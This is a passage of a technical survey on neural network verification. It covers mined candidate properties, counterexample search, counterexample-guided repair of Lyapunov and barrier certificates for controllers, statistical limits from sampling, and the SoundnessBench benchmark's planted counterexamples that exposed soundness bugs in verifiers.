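StochCoarsen seems to offer the best trade-off, achieving most of the gain in coverage with less than a twentieth of Coarsen's verifier calls. OptAdvPrune needs the fewest calls, but it keeps many unnecessary neurons and can drop necessary ones if the attacks miss a counterexample. On a small classifier for breast-cancer data, OptAdvPrune found 25 of the 31 neurons in Coarsen's pattern for one of the two classes. Its estimate must still pass the verifier to count as a proved property.

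The verifier proved Coarsen's pattern for 0, even though it covers nearly as many test images as a typical pattern at δ = 1, so a pattern can be both broad and true. The original patterns at δ = 0.99 were therefore narrower than necessary, because the method chose neurons by how consistently they behaved rather than by whether they were needed for the proof.

### Regions built from labelled data

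Other methods propose regions of the input space directly, without using the hidden neurons. *DeepSafe* (2017) uses labels to group the training inputs into clusters, and treats each cluster as a region where the network's answer should not change. A verifier then proves this or finds a counterexample. The verifier can also prove the weaker property that the network never gives one particular wrong answer in the region.

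Jin, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *AutoSpec*, train a decision tree on the inputs and their correct labels. Each path through the tree sets limits on the input numbers, which gives a box, and the most common label in the box becomes the required output. For numerical outputs, the requirement is a range around the average. On held-out data, the boxes performed very unevenly:

| Task | Numbers per input | Precision | Recall | Pass rate |
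|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy spiral | 2 | 99.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Predicting mobile-network throughput | 4 | 71.9% | 99.97% | 100% |
| Detecting network intrusions | 78 | 99.96% | 100% | 100% |
| Choosing a 5G radio beam | 4,096 | 43.2% | 100% | 100% |

The pass rate is the share of boxes whose accuracy on new data stays above a statistical guarantee. It is 100% even for the radio beams, where the boxes gave the wrong output for more than half of the data, because accuracy counts every data point outside a box as correct. For example, a box that contains 100 of 50,000 data points and is wrong about all 100 has an accuracy of 99.8%, and the method would guarantee at least 99.25% with 95% confidence. The guarantee also uses the same data that produced the boxes, although the theorem behind it assumes a rule chosen independently of that data. Precision is far more informative than accuracy here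 because it counts only the data points inside a box.

Experts wrote more precise properties for the throughput task. Their properties were right for 89.6% of the data they covered, but covered only 39% of the data. The experts could not write any properties for the tasks with 78 and 4,096 inputs.

AutoSpec's boxes describe the correct labels, not the network's behaviour. A small throughput network violated its box by predicting a sharp fall after four rising measurements, which looks like a fault in the network. But when more than a quarter of the data contradicts the boxes, other counterexamples may come from faults in the boxes.

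### Older algorithms as a guide

Neural networks that replace part of a computer system often take over from older algorithms that engineers already trust. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues, 2024) presents SpecTRA, a method that uses those algorithms to propose properties. SpecTRA divides the input space into small boxes and keeps those with enough observations of every older algorithm. It collects all the outputs that the algorithms produced in each box, and discards the box if these include every possible output. It then clusters neighbouring boxes and draws a larger box around each cluster.

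One of the networks in SpecTRA, Pensieve, chooses among six quality levels for streamed video. SpecTRA produced 30 properties for it from two older algorithms. One states that if the buffer holds between 4 and 5 seconds of video and the last three downloads were slow, the network must choose one of the two lowest levels. This is sensible because a higher level could leave the viewer waiting.

However, one of the two older algorithms broke the properties in 13% of the observations they covered, including the training observations from which SpecTRA had built them. The larger boxes fill in gaps between the clustered regions, where the algorithm sometimes behaved differently. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore treat the properties as guidance rather than strict requirements.

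The largest Pensieve network violated the properties in about 2% of the covered test observations. These violations already show that the network doesn't satisfy all 30 properties, so a verifier isn't needed to decide that. The useful next step is to identify the individual properties with no violations and send only those to the verifier.

### Testing rules that already fit

The clearest case of overfitting is in the 2025 Prophecy paper, in which Gopinath and colleagues applied Prophecy to CLIP, a large model that matches images with captions. They used 497 images of cars and trucks to look for rules that predict whether CLIP labels an image correctly. Both rules they report had 100% precision on the training images. On held-out images, precision fell to 67% for the rule that predicts correct labels and 36% for the rule that predicts wrong ones.

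Even these figures make the rules look better than they are. The reported percentages imply a held-out set of 149 images, of which CLIP labelled 100 correctly (67%). The rule for correct answers selected 103 images, and CLIP labelled 69 of them correctly. That is also 67%, so the rule did no better than choosing images at random. The rule for wrong answers selected 11 images, of which CLIP mislabelled four (36%), compared with 33% of the whole set.

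This is unsurprising, because the tool had 263,168 neuron values for each image and only about 350 training images. If each neuron were on or off at random, like a fair coin, the chance that a given neuron would be on for exactly the right images in a set of 18, and off for the rest, would be 1 in 262,144. About one of the 263,168 neurons would then sort those 18 images perfectly by luck. Real neurons don't behave like independent coin flips, and the tree combined several thresholds, but a search through so many possible rules will usually find some that fit by chance.

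Testing on held-out data catches rules like these with little effort, but it is less effective against rules that rarely fail. A rule that fails on 1% of the inputs following its pattern has a 13% chance of passing 200 such inputs, so about 130 out of 1,000 such rules would pass. If the team then picks the rule with the best held-out score, it has used that data for selection too and needs another set to test that rule.

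A falsifier can search the parts of the region that the held-out data doesn't cover, starting from inputs that support the rule. For the false toy rule "N12 off", the search can start at the recorded input (0, −1), where the margin y1 − y2 is 1. A single PGD step of 0.6 moves it to (−0.6, −0.4). N12 is still off there, but both scores are zero, so y1 is not greater than y2 and the rule is false, even though none of the five recorded inputs is a counterexample.

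In a larger network, the search must find an input that follows the pattern but gets the wrong class. The inputs that follow a pattern rarely form a box, so clipping each input value to a range is not enough to keep the search within the pattern. One solution is to treat the values of the pattern's neurons as additional outputs of the network. An input then violates the property if these outputs have the signs the pattern requires and the predicted class is wrong. DNNF, which rewrites properties for adversarial attacks, can handle conditions of this form. The additional outputs should be the neurons' values before the ReLU, because the value after it has zero gradient when a neuron is off.

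An ordinary attack is a poor substitute for such a search, as a 2024 experiment by Geng and colleagues illustrates. They estimated patterns for VGG-19, an image classifier too large for their verifier, and generated 100 adversarial examples for each selected image. The patterns excluded all of these examples, but the attacks were designed only to change the network's answer, not to follow the pattern. OptAdvPrune had also built the smaller patterns from neurons that change state under such attacks, so those patterns were likely to exclude the new examples. An attack that penalised every departure from the pattern would have been a much harder test.

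## How do counterexamples help to repair a false candidate?

A team can usually discard a mined rule that fails a test, because the same data yields many others. But someone who has to show that a particular robot is safe must change a false candidate until it is true. Counterexamples help because each one can be added to the training data. Much of this work concerns certificate functions for controllers, where the candidate is a trained network and its first version is usually false.

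### Lyapunov functions and barrier functions

A controller repeatedly reads the state of a system, such as the position and speed of a drone, and chooses an action. Engineers want to know what happens over an unlimited number of steps, which no simulation can cover. A certificate function replaces that question with a condition on a single step, which a verifier can check for every state in a box.

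A Lyapunov function V proves stability, meaning that the system returns to a target state. It works like a measure of energy, which is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step. In their tutorial, Li and colleagues write the last requirement as

V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ) V(x)

where κ is a small positive number. The inequality often holds only near the target, so the certificate covers only the states where V(x) is below some threshold ρ. The property for the verifier is then that, for every x in the box, either V(x) is at least ρ, or V falls by the required fraction and the next state is still in the box.

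A barrier function proves that a system is safe, meaning that it never enters a forbidden state. The function is positive inside a region of safe states and zero at the region's edge. For a system that moves continuously, the function must never fall faster than a fixed multiple of its current value. Near the edge that value is almost zero, so the function can fall only very slowly and the system can't cross.

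Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, use a close relative called a value function, which is zero or negative on the certified region. It must meet two conditions at every state x with V(x) ≤ 0:

- The state x respects the safety limits.
- V(next state) ≤ 0, so the system stays in the region.

A system that starts in such a region never breaks the limits. Training alone rarely produces one, because it reduces the average error over sampled states, while the conditions must hold without exception. Yang and colleagues describe a robot dog whose value network, which another team had trained without verification, rated a starting state as safe, but the robot then came too close to an obstacle.

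### Two rounds on a small system

Suppose a system's state is a single position x, and the safety limit is |x| ≤ 1. Without control, x grows by half at each step. The controller subtracts x, but it can't change the position by more than 0.4 per step. So within 0.4 of the centre, the position halves at each step. Further out, the next distance from the centre is 1.5|x| − 0.4. At a distance of 0.8 the system stays where it is, and beyond that it drifts away. The largest valid region is therefore |x| ≤ 0.8, but the training program isn't given this information.

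Let the candidate be V(x) = |x| − c, where c is the only number that training adjusts. The certified region is then |x| ≤ c. Four versions of the candidate look like this:

| c | Violating states | Share of the region | Example of a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | \|x\| above 0.933 | 6.7% | 0.95 → 1.025 |
| 0.94 | \|x\| above 0.893 | 5.0% | 0.90 → 0.95 |
| 0.82 | \|x\| above 0.813 | 0.8% | 0.82 → 0.83 |
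| 0.75 | none | 0% | 0.75 → 0.725 |

In the first round, training on sampled states gives c = 1. A search with 100 random states will almost certainly find a violation, for example at 0.95. Training on that state lowers c to 0.94. This excludes 0.95 from the region but makes 0.90 a new counterexample, because 0.90 leads to 0.95. After a few more updates, c reaches 0.82, where 100 random states have a 44% chance of missing every violation. If they do, the loop calls the verifier, which returns a counterexample such as 0.82.

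In the second round, training on this state lowers c to 0.75. The search finds no counterexample, and this time the verifier proves the candidate. States within 0.4 of the centre move to within 0.2 of it, and the other states in the region end up at most 1.5 × 0.75 − 0.4 = 0.725 away. The proved region covers 94% of the largest valid region.

The violating strip on each side has width (c − 0.8)/3. Each repair narrows the strips, which makes the remaining violations harder to find at random. A gradient search would do much better, because it would move straight to the edge of the region, where the violation is largest. But with six state numbers, the edge is a five-dimensional surface, and the violations may occupy only small patches of it.

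### How often the search misses a violation

Yang and colleagues ran such a loop on nine control tasks. It starts with a value network trained on sampled states. Each iteration searches for counterexamples by taking ten gradient steps from a batch of 1,000 states, then trains the network on the stored counterexamples. When the search has found none for a set number of iterations, the loop calls an exact verifier. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the loop stores it and resumes the search.

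All the value networks have two hidden layers of 32 neurons. In the table, the repair time includes failed verifier calls. The last column gives the share of truly safe states that the proved region contains, as estimated by simulation.

| Task | State numbers | Iterations | Repair time | Verifier calls | Final proof | Safe states covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator (a point pushed along a line) | 2 | 1,200 | 29 s | 1 | 0.5 s | 94% |
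| Pendulum | 2 | 1,100 | 31 s | 1 | 3.9 s | 96% |
| Unicycle | 3 | 6,900 | 175 s | 1 | 11.6 s | 91% |
| Lane keeping | 4 | 5,900 | 185 s | 4 | 1.4 s | 75% |
| Quadrotor | 4 | 1,600 | 55 s | 1 | 2.9 s | 91% |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 2,400 | 83 s | 1 | 172 s | 40% |
| Point mass | 4 | 8,600 | 322 s | 4 | 48 s | 59% |
| Robot dog | 5 | 6,300 | 334 s | 2 | 312 s | 87% |
| Robot arm | 6 | 25,200 | 854 s | 15 | 5.5 s | 40% |

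The loop called the verifier 30 times and 21 calls failed, so 70% of the candidates that had survived the search were still false. The robot arm accounts for 14 of the failures, and five tasks needed only one call, so the 70% reflects hard tasks more than typical ones. The candidates were also successive versions of the same few networks, so they were not independent tests. Even so, on the robot arm, a search that found no counterexample was weak evidence that the candidate was true, although the search had started from millions of states by then.

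Ordinary PGD only has to stay in a box, but for these properties the search must also stay in the region where V(x) ≤ 0, whose edge depends on the network. If steps that would leave the region are only shortened, the search gets stuck at the edge, even if there is a violation a little further along. Yang and colleagues also turn these steps towards the direction of the edge, so the search can slide along it. For lane keeping, this reduced the repair time from 2,370 to 185 seconds. On the robot arm, the loop with the simpler search had not finished after 100,000 iterations.

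Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, try to map whole violating regions instead of collecting single points. They sample states, label each one by whether it violates a condition, and train a set of decision trees on the labels. The trees divide the state space into boxes, and the loop draws new training states from the boxes marked as violating. It checks each state exactly before using it, so an inaccurate box only wastes some samples. On four of the nine tasks and a new one with a small racing car, the loop finished sooner with this method than with gradient search and generally certified larger regions. The trees can only learn about violations that appear among the sampled states, so they can miss very rare ones, and the loop therefore still ends with a verifier.

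The annual verification competition uses networks from these nine tasks as a benchmark called cersyve. According to Ladner and colleagues, each task has one network from before the repair and one from after it, so the benchmark tests verifiers on likely false candidates as well as repaired ones.

### True candidates that are hard to prove

Removing counterexamples makes a candidate more likely to be true, but not necessarily easier to prove. The verifier's bounds may be too loose to prove the condition at some states where it holds, and counterexamples don't identify those states. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) therefore train on the bounds themselves in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*. Their method, CT-BaB, adjusts a controller and its Lyapunov function together, so it can remove a violation by changing the robot's behaviour, the Lyapunov function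 or both.

CT-BaB divides the state space into small boxes. Bound propagation computes a guaranteed upper limit on the violation in each box. This limit has a gradient with respect to the networks' weights, so training can adjust the weights to push it down to zero or below. After each pass through the boxes, the method halves every box on which the property is still unproved, along the side that reduces the training loss most. A PGD search in each box adds a small term to the loss, which helps to remove obvious counterexamples early. After training, α,β-CROWN attempts the full proof, starting from the boxes made during training.

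Shi and colleagues compared CT-BaB with an earlier method that trains only on counterexamples. The 2D quadrotor is a drone that moves in a vertical plane. In the version with a sensor, the controller estimates the drone's state from distance measurements, and the estimation errors count as additional state numbers. The last two columns give the certified region as a share of the box, calculated from the volumes in the paper.

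| System | State numbers | Counterexamples: training + proof | CT-BaB: training + proof | Region, counterexamples | Region, CT-BaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 8.4 min + 33 s | 1.7 min + 1.8 s | 41% | 88% |
| 2D quadrotor | 6 | 8.1 min + 1.1 h | 1.5 h + 49 s | 0.06% | 1.0% |
| 2D quadrotor with sensor | 8 | 7.5 min + 8.9 h | 2.0 h + 0.8 h | 0.0007% | 0.11% |

CT-BaB moves much of the work from the proof to the training. For the quadrotor without a sensor, the total time was longer, but the certified region was 16 times as large. With a sensor, the total time fell from 9 hours to 2.8, and the region was 164 times as large. That saving depended on reusing the boxes from training. Without them, the verifier had not finished after 12 hours.

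The size of the gain also depends on the versions compared. Li and colleagues report that certified training makes a 2D quadrotor five times faster to verify, but the proof times in the table differ by a factor of about 80. Verifiers have improved too. According to Kaulen and colleagues, a technique added to α,β-CROWN in 2025 more than halved its running time on neural Lyapunov functions.

### Repairs that never finish or weaken the claim

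The loop is not guaranteed to end. In the one-dimensional example, suppose each update lowered c only to the bottom of the violating strip. The amount by which c exceeds 0.8 would then shrink by a third each time and never reach zero. Starting from c = 1, ten updates would bring c to 0.8035, with violations in only 0.14% of the region. Random tests would rarely find them, while the verifier would return another counterexample in every round. Training should therefore aim to satisfy the condition with a safety margin, and Shi and colleagues include a margin of 0.0001 in their loss.

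In a larger network, changing the weights to correct one state also changes the output at others. Shi and colleagues note that boxes they had already proved could develop new counterexamples as training continued. Storing old counterexamples and training on them again helps, but Yang and colleagues list forgetting as one reason the search might never stop finding counterexamples. They also warn that the search may keep missing violations that the verifier finds, or that the proof may take too long. They stopped any run that reached 100,000 iterations or two hours.

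The loop can also succeed by weakening the claim until it is almost worthless. Certifying fewer states makes the conditions easier to satisfy, just as narrowing a mined rule makes it easier to prove. In the example, c = 0 passes every test and can be proved, but it certifies only the state where the system is already at rest. Without a safeguard against this, Yang and colleagues' loop finished after just 3,500 iterations on the robot arm, and the certified region was empty. For the pole on a cart, the region covered 1.4% of the safe states.

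Their remedy is to look for safe states just outside the region that enter it on the next step. Adding such a state to a valid region keeps the region valid, because the region already covers everything that happens afterwards. With c = 0.75, for example, the state 0.76 leads to 0.74, so the region can grow to include 0.76. Repeating this brings c closer to 0.8. A proof of a certificate means little unless we know how large a region it covers. On the robot arm, the remedy raised the share of safe states from zero to 40%, but it took seven times as many iterations. CT-BaB uses a simpler remedy, adding a penalty whenever too few randomly chosen states fall inside the region.

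### Searching a learned stand-in for the real system

A proof also depends on how the system is described to the verifier. For tasks with nonlinear motion, Yang and colleagues replaced the physical equations with a small network trained on simulated steps, because their verifier could handle only piecewise linear functions. Clement and colleagues did the same, and their safety guarantee holds only if the learned model matches the real system exactly throughout the certified region. They drove a physical model car on an unfamiliar track without a violation, which is encouraging but doesn't show that the match is exact.

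Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025), in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, use a learned stand-in only to find counterexamples, so it doesn't need to be exact. The system under test can be any program that they can run, such as a simulation of a vehicle. Their tool, FLEXIFAL, works as follows:

1. It runs the system many times from random starting states with random control inputs, and records the state at regular intervals.
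2. It trains a network to predict the state from the starting state, the inputs and the elapsed time.
3. It searches this network for a run that ends in an unsafe state, using PGD, other attacks or a verifier.
4. It replays the run on the system itself. If the real run is unsafe too, the counterexample is genuine. Otherwise the tool excludes that run and searches again until time runs out.

The network gives the tool gradients that the original program may not provide, and it lets the tool use attacks designed for neural networks. Kundu and colleagues choose the network's size by how often it leads to a confirmed counterexample on a fixed set of problems. Building the network takes a lot of computation, so the tool can also use a decision tree instead. A tree takes less computation to train, and its branches indicate which inputs lead to unsafe runs.

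Replaying counterexamples on the real system removes spurious ones, but it cannot reveal violations that the stand-in misses. Suppose a stand-in for the one-dimensional system has learned that the controller can move the position by at most 0.36 per step, instead of 0.4. For c = 0.75, it predicts that 0.75 leads to 0.765, outside the region. The replay gives 0.725, so the tool rejects the counterexample. Now suppose the stand-in has learned a limit of 0.45. For c = 0.82, it predicts that 0.82 leads to 0.78, and it shows no violation anywhere in the region. The real system moves to 0.83, outside the region, but the tool misses this violation because it has no counterexample to replay.

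## What does it show when no counterexample is found?

Suppose a tester draws n inputs at random and the network passes on all of them. If a fraction q of the inputs violates the property, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − q)ⁿ. A large q would make this very unlikely, so a clean run is evidence that q is small. Setting the probability to 5% turns this into a number:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives q ≈ 3/n

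The 3 in the limit 3/n comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 1,000 samples without a counterexample, the tester can say with 95% confidence that at most 0.3% of inputs violate the property. After a million such samples, the limit is three in a million. For 99.9% confidence, the limit after n samples is 6.9/n.

The 95% means that if more than 3/n of the inputs violated the property, fewer than 5% of runs of n random points would find no violation. It is not the probability that the property is true. For candidate B, 1,000 random points will usually all pass, and the tester would conclude that at most 0.3% of the box violates the condition. That conclusion is correct, since the true share is 0.0074%, but the candidate is still false. Refuting it with 95% probability takes about 40,000 random points.

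Testing many candidates also requires more samples, since some false ones will pass by luck. To be 95% confident that the limits for 1,000 candidates all hold, the tester has to set each one at 9.9/n instead of 3/n.

### What the limit leaves out

The limit applies only to the distribution that the tester sampled. Suppose a system that uses the toy network mostly operates near the origin, with x1 and x2 both between 0 and 0.01. Two thirds of those inputs violate candidate B, although almost none of the inputs in the whole box do. An attacker can choose a violating input every time.

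The formula also requires independent samples. Sobol points aren't independent, because each is placed to fill the gaps left by the others. Successive points of a gradient search aren't either, because each is computed from the one before. On candidate B, PGD with a step of 0.01 stalls when it starts at (0.5, 0), and repeating the search from there a thousand times would add no evidence. Inputs used to derive the candidate must also be excluded, since a mined rule fits them by construction.

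Random restarts are a partial exception, because each restart is an independent trial of the whole search. After 1,000 failed restarts, the tester can be 95% confident that at most 0.3% of starting points lead this search to a counterexample. On candidate B, more than half of the starting points do, but in another network, almost none may do so. How much a failed search shows therefore depends on the shape of the network's output, which the tester usually doesn't know.

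### The effect of the number of inputs

Suppose the violations fill a box that is a tenth as wide as the input region in every dimension. With d inputs, this box takes up 10⁻ᵈ of the region. The table shows how many random samples would give a 95% chance of landing at least one in the box, and how long they would take at a million runs per second.

| Inputs | Share of the region | Samples needed | Time |
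|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 300 | under a millisecond |
| 5 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 0.3 seconds |
| 10 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 8 hours |
| 20 | 10⁻²⁰ | 3 × 10²⁰ | about 10 million years |
| 100 | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 3 × 10¹⁰⁰ | about 10⁸⁷ years |

Random sampling is a reasonable way to look for violations of this size in an ACAS Xu network, which has five inputs, but it would almost certainly miss them in a network with 100 inputs.

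The limit of 3/n does not depend on the number of inputs, but the width of a box with that volume does. A thousand samples with no violations give a limit of 0.3% of the region. With five inputs, a box of that volume spans 31% of each input's range. With 100 inputs, it spans 94%, so the samples do not rule out a violating box nearly as wide as the region itself.

Sampling can find violations easily even when a network has many inputs. If a network with 100 inputs fails whenever two particular inputs each lie in a certain tenth of their ranges, whatever the other 98 are, then 1% of the region violates the property and 300 random samples will probably include a violation. Violations are harder to find when more inputs must take particular values at the same time.

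### Counterexamples hidden on purpose

Researchers need false properties with known counterexamples to measure how often a strong search misses violations. Ordinary benchmarks rarely provide such properties. In the 2023 competition, for example, the verifier Marabou reported proving every property in the vision transformer benchmark, and no other tool found a counterexample. Marabou's result later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

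Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, solved this by training networks that contain errors at known points. For each network, they proceeded as follows:

1. They generated 20 random inputs, gave each a random label (0 or 1), and drew a box around each one. The boxes extend 0.2 or 0.5 in every direction and do not overlap.
2. In ten of the boxes, they chose a random point near a corner and gave it the opposite label.
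3. They trained the network to misclassify those ten points, and to classify correctly the inputs that PGD found in all 20 boxes.
4. They then attacked the boxes with PGD, using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and with AutoAttack. They kept a planted counterexample only if all these attacks had failed to find a violation in its box.

The two training goals conflict, because an error at one point tends to spread to its neighbours, where PGD can find it. Zhou and colleagues therefore stopped rewarding the network for a planted error once the wrong class led by 0.01. They also trained on the attack inputs from the last 300 rounds, since correcting only the newest ones tended to undo earlier corrections. In tests on one type of network, an average of 5.8 to 10 of the ten planted points stayed hidden with the limit on the lead, compared with at most 1.2 without it. None stayed hidden when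 training used only the newest attack inputs.

The finished benchmark has 26 networks. All 260 planted points became real counterexamples, but the attacks missed 206 of them. The attacks also found nothing in the 260 boxes without planted points. In total, they found no counterexample for 466 properties, of which at least 206 (44%) are false. PGD alone could take up to five million steps on each property.

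The surviving counterexamples lie very close to inputs that the network classifies correctly. The mean distance to the decision boundary was 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ in one network with 25 inputs and 7.3 × 10⁻⁴ in a vision transformer with 75 inputs. A box reaching that far from a planted point would fill about 10⁻⁸² of the input region in the first network and 10⁻¹⁸³ in the second. The real violating areas may extend further in some directions, but random sampling would almost certainly miss them.

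SoundnessBench shows that a very thorough search can fail to find a counterexample to a false property. Its results can't be used to estimate how often this happens in ordinary networks, because its networks were trained on random labels to defeat particular attacks.

### What the hidden counterexamples revealed about verifiers

Many verifiers run PGD first, so an easy counterexample never reaches the part of the program that constructs proofs. A hidden one does, and any "proof" of the property then exposes a bug. Zhou and colleagues tested α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and two versions of Marabou, with 100 seconds per property. They found false proofs on five networks:

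| Network | Hidden counterexamples | Verifier | False proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, 75 inputs | 1 | α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT | 1 each |
| Average pooling, 25 inputs | 9 | α,β-CROWN | 6 or 9, depending on the splitting method |
| Average pooling, 25 inputs | 9 | NeuralSAT | 3 or 9, depending on the splitting method |
| Tanh activation, 75 inputs | 10 | Marabou, 2023 version | 10 |
| Vision transformer, 25 inputs | 10 | Marabou, 2023 version | 9 |
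| Vision transformer, 75 inputs | 10 | Marabou, 2023 version | 10 |

The errors of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from auto_LiRPA, a library that both use to compute bounds. An average-pooling layer slides a small window across its input and averages the values inside. The library computed bounds as if the window always moved by its own width. In these networks the window moved by a different distance, so the library returned wrong bounds without a warning. Its developers have since fixed the bug. Marabou's developers suspect that its errors come from the connection to an external solver, but the exact cause remains unknown.

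A verifier can also pass this benchmark and still be unsound. Zhou and colleagues deliberately introduced two kinds of bugs into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT and tested them on four networks, and the less severe bugs went undetected. When the bug shrank the verifiers' bounds, the first false proof appeared only at a shrinkage of 26% to 50%, depending on the network and tool. When the bug made the verifiers discard subproblems at random, the first false proof appeared only when 38% to 45% of them were discarded.

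Ordinary test runs can also reveal errors in the verifier. According to Ladner and colleagues, ACT, a verifier in the 2026 competition, compares the values from sample runs with the bounds it has computed. A single value outside its bounds shows that the verifier is wrong, even if the property is true.

The 2025 competition included a version of SoundnessBench with 50 properties, all false. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, whose team had proposed the benchmark, found counterexamples for all 50. NeuralSAT found 30 and reported 12 other properties as proved, while CORA found none and reported 18 as proved. Scoring with zero tolerance credited these 30 incorrect proof claims as correct, while scoring with a small tolerance penalised them. For future competitions, the organisers are considering scoring against known answers wherever they exist.

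### Verdicts based on a failed search

SobolBox reports that a property holds if its search finds no counterexample. It treats the most extreme outputs it has found as the limits of what the network can produce, and checks whether those satisfy the property. Its developer describes the resulting verdict as "high-confidence but unsound".

In the regular track of the 2025 competition, with zero tolerance, 55 of SobolBox's answers were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The table gives its results on six of the nine benchmarks it entered; it received no penalties on the other three.

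| Benchmark | Inputs | "Holds" verdicts credited | Counterexamples credited | Wrong or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLL Verify Bench | 2 | 15 | 17 | 0 |
| LinearizeNN | 4 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| cGAN | 5 | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 118 | 43 | 1 |
| safeNLP | 30 | 795 | 215 | 21 |
| SAT ReLU | 2–100 | 0 | 10 | 33 |

On benchmarks with at most five inputs, the tool was almost always right, which fits the calculation for small dimensions. But these benchmarks also differ from the others in their networks and properties, so the number of inputs may not be the only reason.

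When the organisers allowed a small tolerance, the number of wrong or unsupported answers rose from 55 to 437. The whole increase came from safeNLP, where the number rose from 21 to 403, and Kaulen and colleagues do not explain why.

The higher figure still seems closer to the truth. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 safeNLP properties, proving 433 and refuting 647. With zero tolerance, SobolBox received credit for 795 "holds" verdicts, so at least 362 of those verdicts were for properties that α,β-CROWN had refuted. SobolBox found only 215 counterexamples, about a third as many as α,β-CROWN.

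### False properties that random sampling can never refute

SAT ReLU, the benchmark built from 3-SAT formulas, contains properties that are false even though q is zero. The formulas have 2 to 100 variables and between one and five clauses per variable, and each network has two outputs:

- y1 reaches 1 only if the input satisfies every clause.
- y2 is positive unless every input number is exactly 0 or exactly 1.

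A counterexample must have y1 at least 1 and y2 at most 0, so it is a corner of the box whose 0/1 coordinates satisfy the formula. Corners have no volume, so in exact arithmetic a uniformly random point hits one with probability zero. The limit of 3/n would be correct after any number of samples without a counterexample, but it would not help determine whether the property is true.

Sampling only corners, where every input is zero or one, helps with small formulas. A random corner satisfies a typical clause with probability 7/8. With 100 variables and 300 clauses, on average about four in 10¹⁸ corners satisfy every clause, so solutions are still far too rare to find by guessing.

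Tools that use the network's structure do much better. In 2025, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, CORA and PyRAT each found counterexamples for all 50 solvable formulas. SobolBox found ten, and the organisers penalised 33 of its other answers. The published counts do not separate wrong "holds" verdicts from counterexamples that failed the check.

PyRAT proved the property for only nine of the 50 unsolvable formulas. If it had reported "holds" whenever its search found no counterexample, all its answers here would have been correct, but nobody could have known that without already knowing which formulas were unsolvable.

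### When a statistical guarantee is enough

Some researchers think that requiring a property to hold for every input is often wrong. In *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling*, Mangal, Nori and Orso argue that the inputs a network receives in use come from some distribution, so a network that fails only on very unlikely inputs may reasonably count as robust. They add that training is itself random, so a trained network will rarely behave correctly on every input. On this view, verification should check that the probability of a violation is below some limit.

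When a property allows a small fraction of inputs to fail, one counterexample no longer refutes it, and enough samples without a failure support it directly. If the limit is 0.1% of inputs, 3,000 samples without a failure are enough for 95% confidence that the property holds. With one failure in n samples, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.7/n, so testers would need about 4,700 samples. They must fix the number of samples in advance, because adding more until the result looks good makes the stated confidence too high.

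The approach suits random disturbances such as sensor noise, provided the team can sample them realistically. It is unsuitable when someone may attack the network, because an attacker can deliberately choose a rare input that fails. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that the input distribution is usually unknown and has to be estimated from data. Very low failure limits also require many samples. Showing that fewer than one input in a billion fails takes three billion samples without a failure, so they propose using symbolic analysis of the network to reduce the number.

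### Learning a simple model with a statistical guarantee

Counting passes and failures ignores the margins. *Towards Practical Robustness Analysis for DNNs based on PAC-Model Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2021) introduced DeepPAC, a tool that uses them. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". A network is PAC robust in a box if, with confidence 1 − η, its answer stays correct on at least a fraction 1 − ε of inputs drawn from a chosen distribution. This is the same kind of statement as the 3/n limit.

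DeepPAC applies a stricter test than finding no counterexample among the samples. It samples the box, records how far the correct class's score exceeds each other class's score, and fits a linear formula to each of these differences. The fit minimizes λ, the largest error on the samples. A theorem from control engineering then guarantees, with confidence 1 − η, that the formulas are within λ of the network on at least a share 1 − ε of all inputs. DeepPAC then subtracts λ from each formula and checks that the result is positive at the corner of the box where it is lowest, which means it is positive everywhere in the box.

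If the check succeeds, the network is also PAC robust, because the real lead must be positive on every input where the formulas are within λ of the network. The guarantee still allows a share ε of inputs to violate the property. But the test is stricter than counting passes, because a lead that shrinks towards one corner causes a rejection even if no sample fails.

For example, the best linear fit to Candidate B's margin is off by up to about 0.1. With this error subtracted, the formula falls to about −0.21 at the corner (0, 0.01), so DeepPAC's test would not declare the network robust, while 1,000 pass-or-fail samples would probably miss the problem. However, the true version of the property, with x2 at or below zero, would also fail the test because a single linear formula fits the network too loosely there, so failing the test doesn't refute a property.

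The theorem requires at least

K = (2/ε) × (ln(1/η) + m)

samples, where m is the number of quantities the fit adjusts. With five inputs and one competing class, these are five coefficients, a constant and λ, so m is 7. For ε = 1% and η = 0.1%, K is about 2,800. With 784 inputs it is about 159,000, whereas a pass-or-fail test needs 691 clean samples in either case. The stricter test takes more runs, but their number does not depend on the size of the network. Li and colleagues applied DeepPAC to 20 image classifiers, one of them with almost 37 million neurons. They found that it gave more precise results than an earlier statistical tool, which tended to overestimate how large a change the networks could withstand.

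### Conformal guarantees

Conformal inference gives a limit on a measured quantity without assuming anything about the shape of its distribution. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) explain how it works for neural networks in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*. The tester draws random inputs, called the calibration set, and computes a score for each, such as the error of a simpler model. If a new input comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to take any place in the combined ranking. With 999 calibration scores, for example, the probability that a new score is no larger than the 990th smallest of them is at least 99%.

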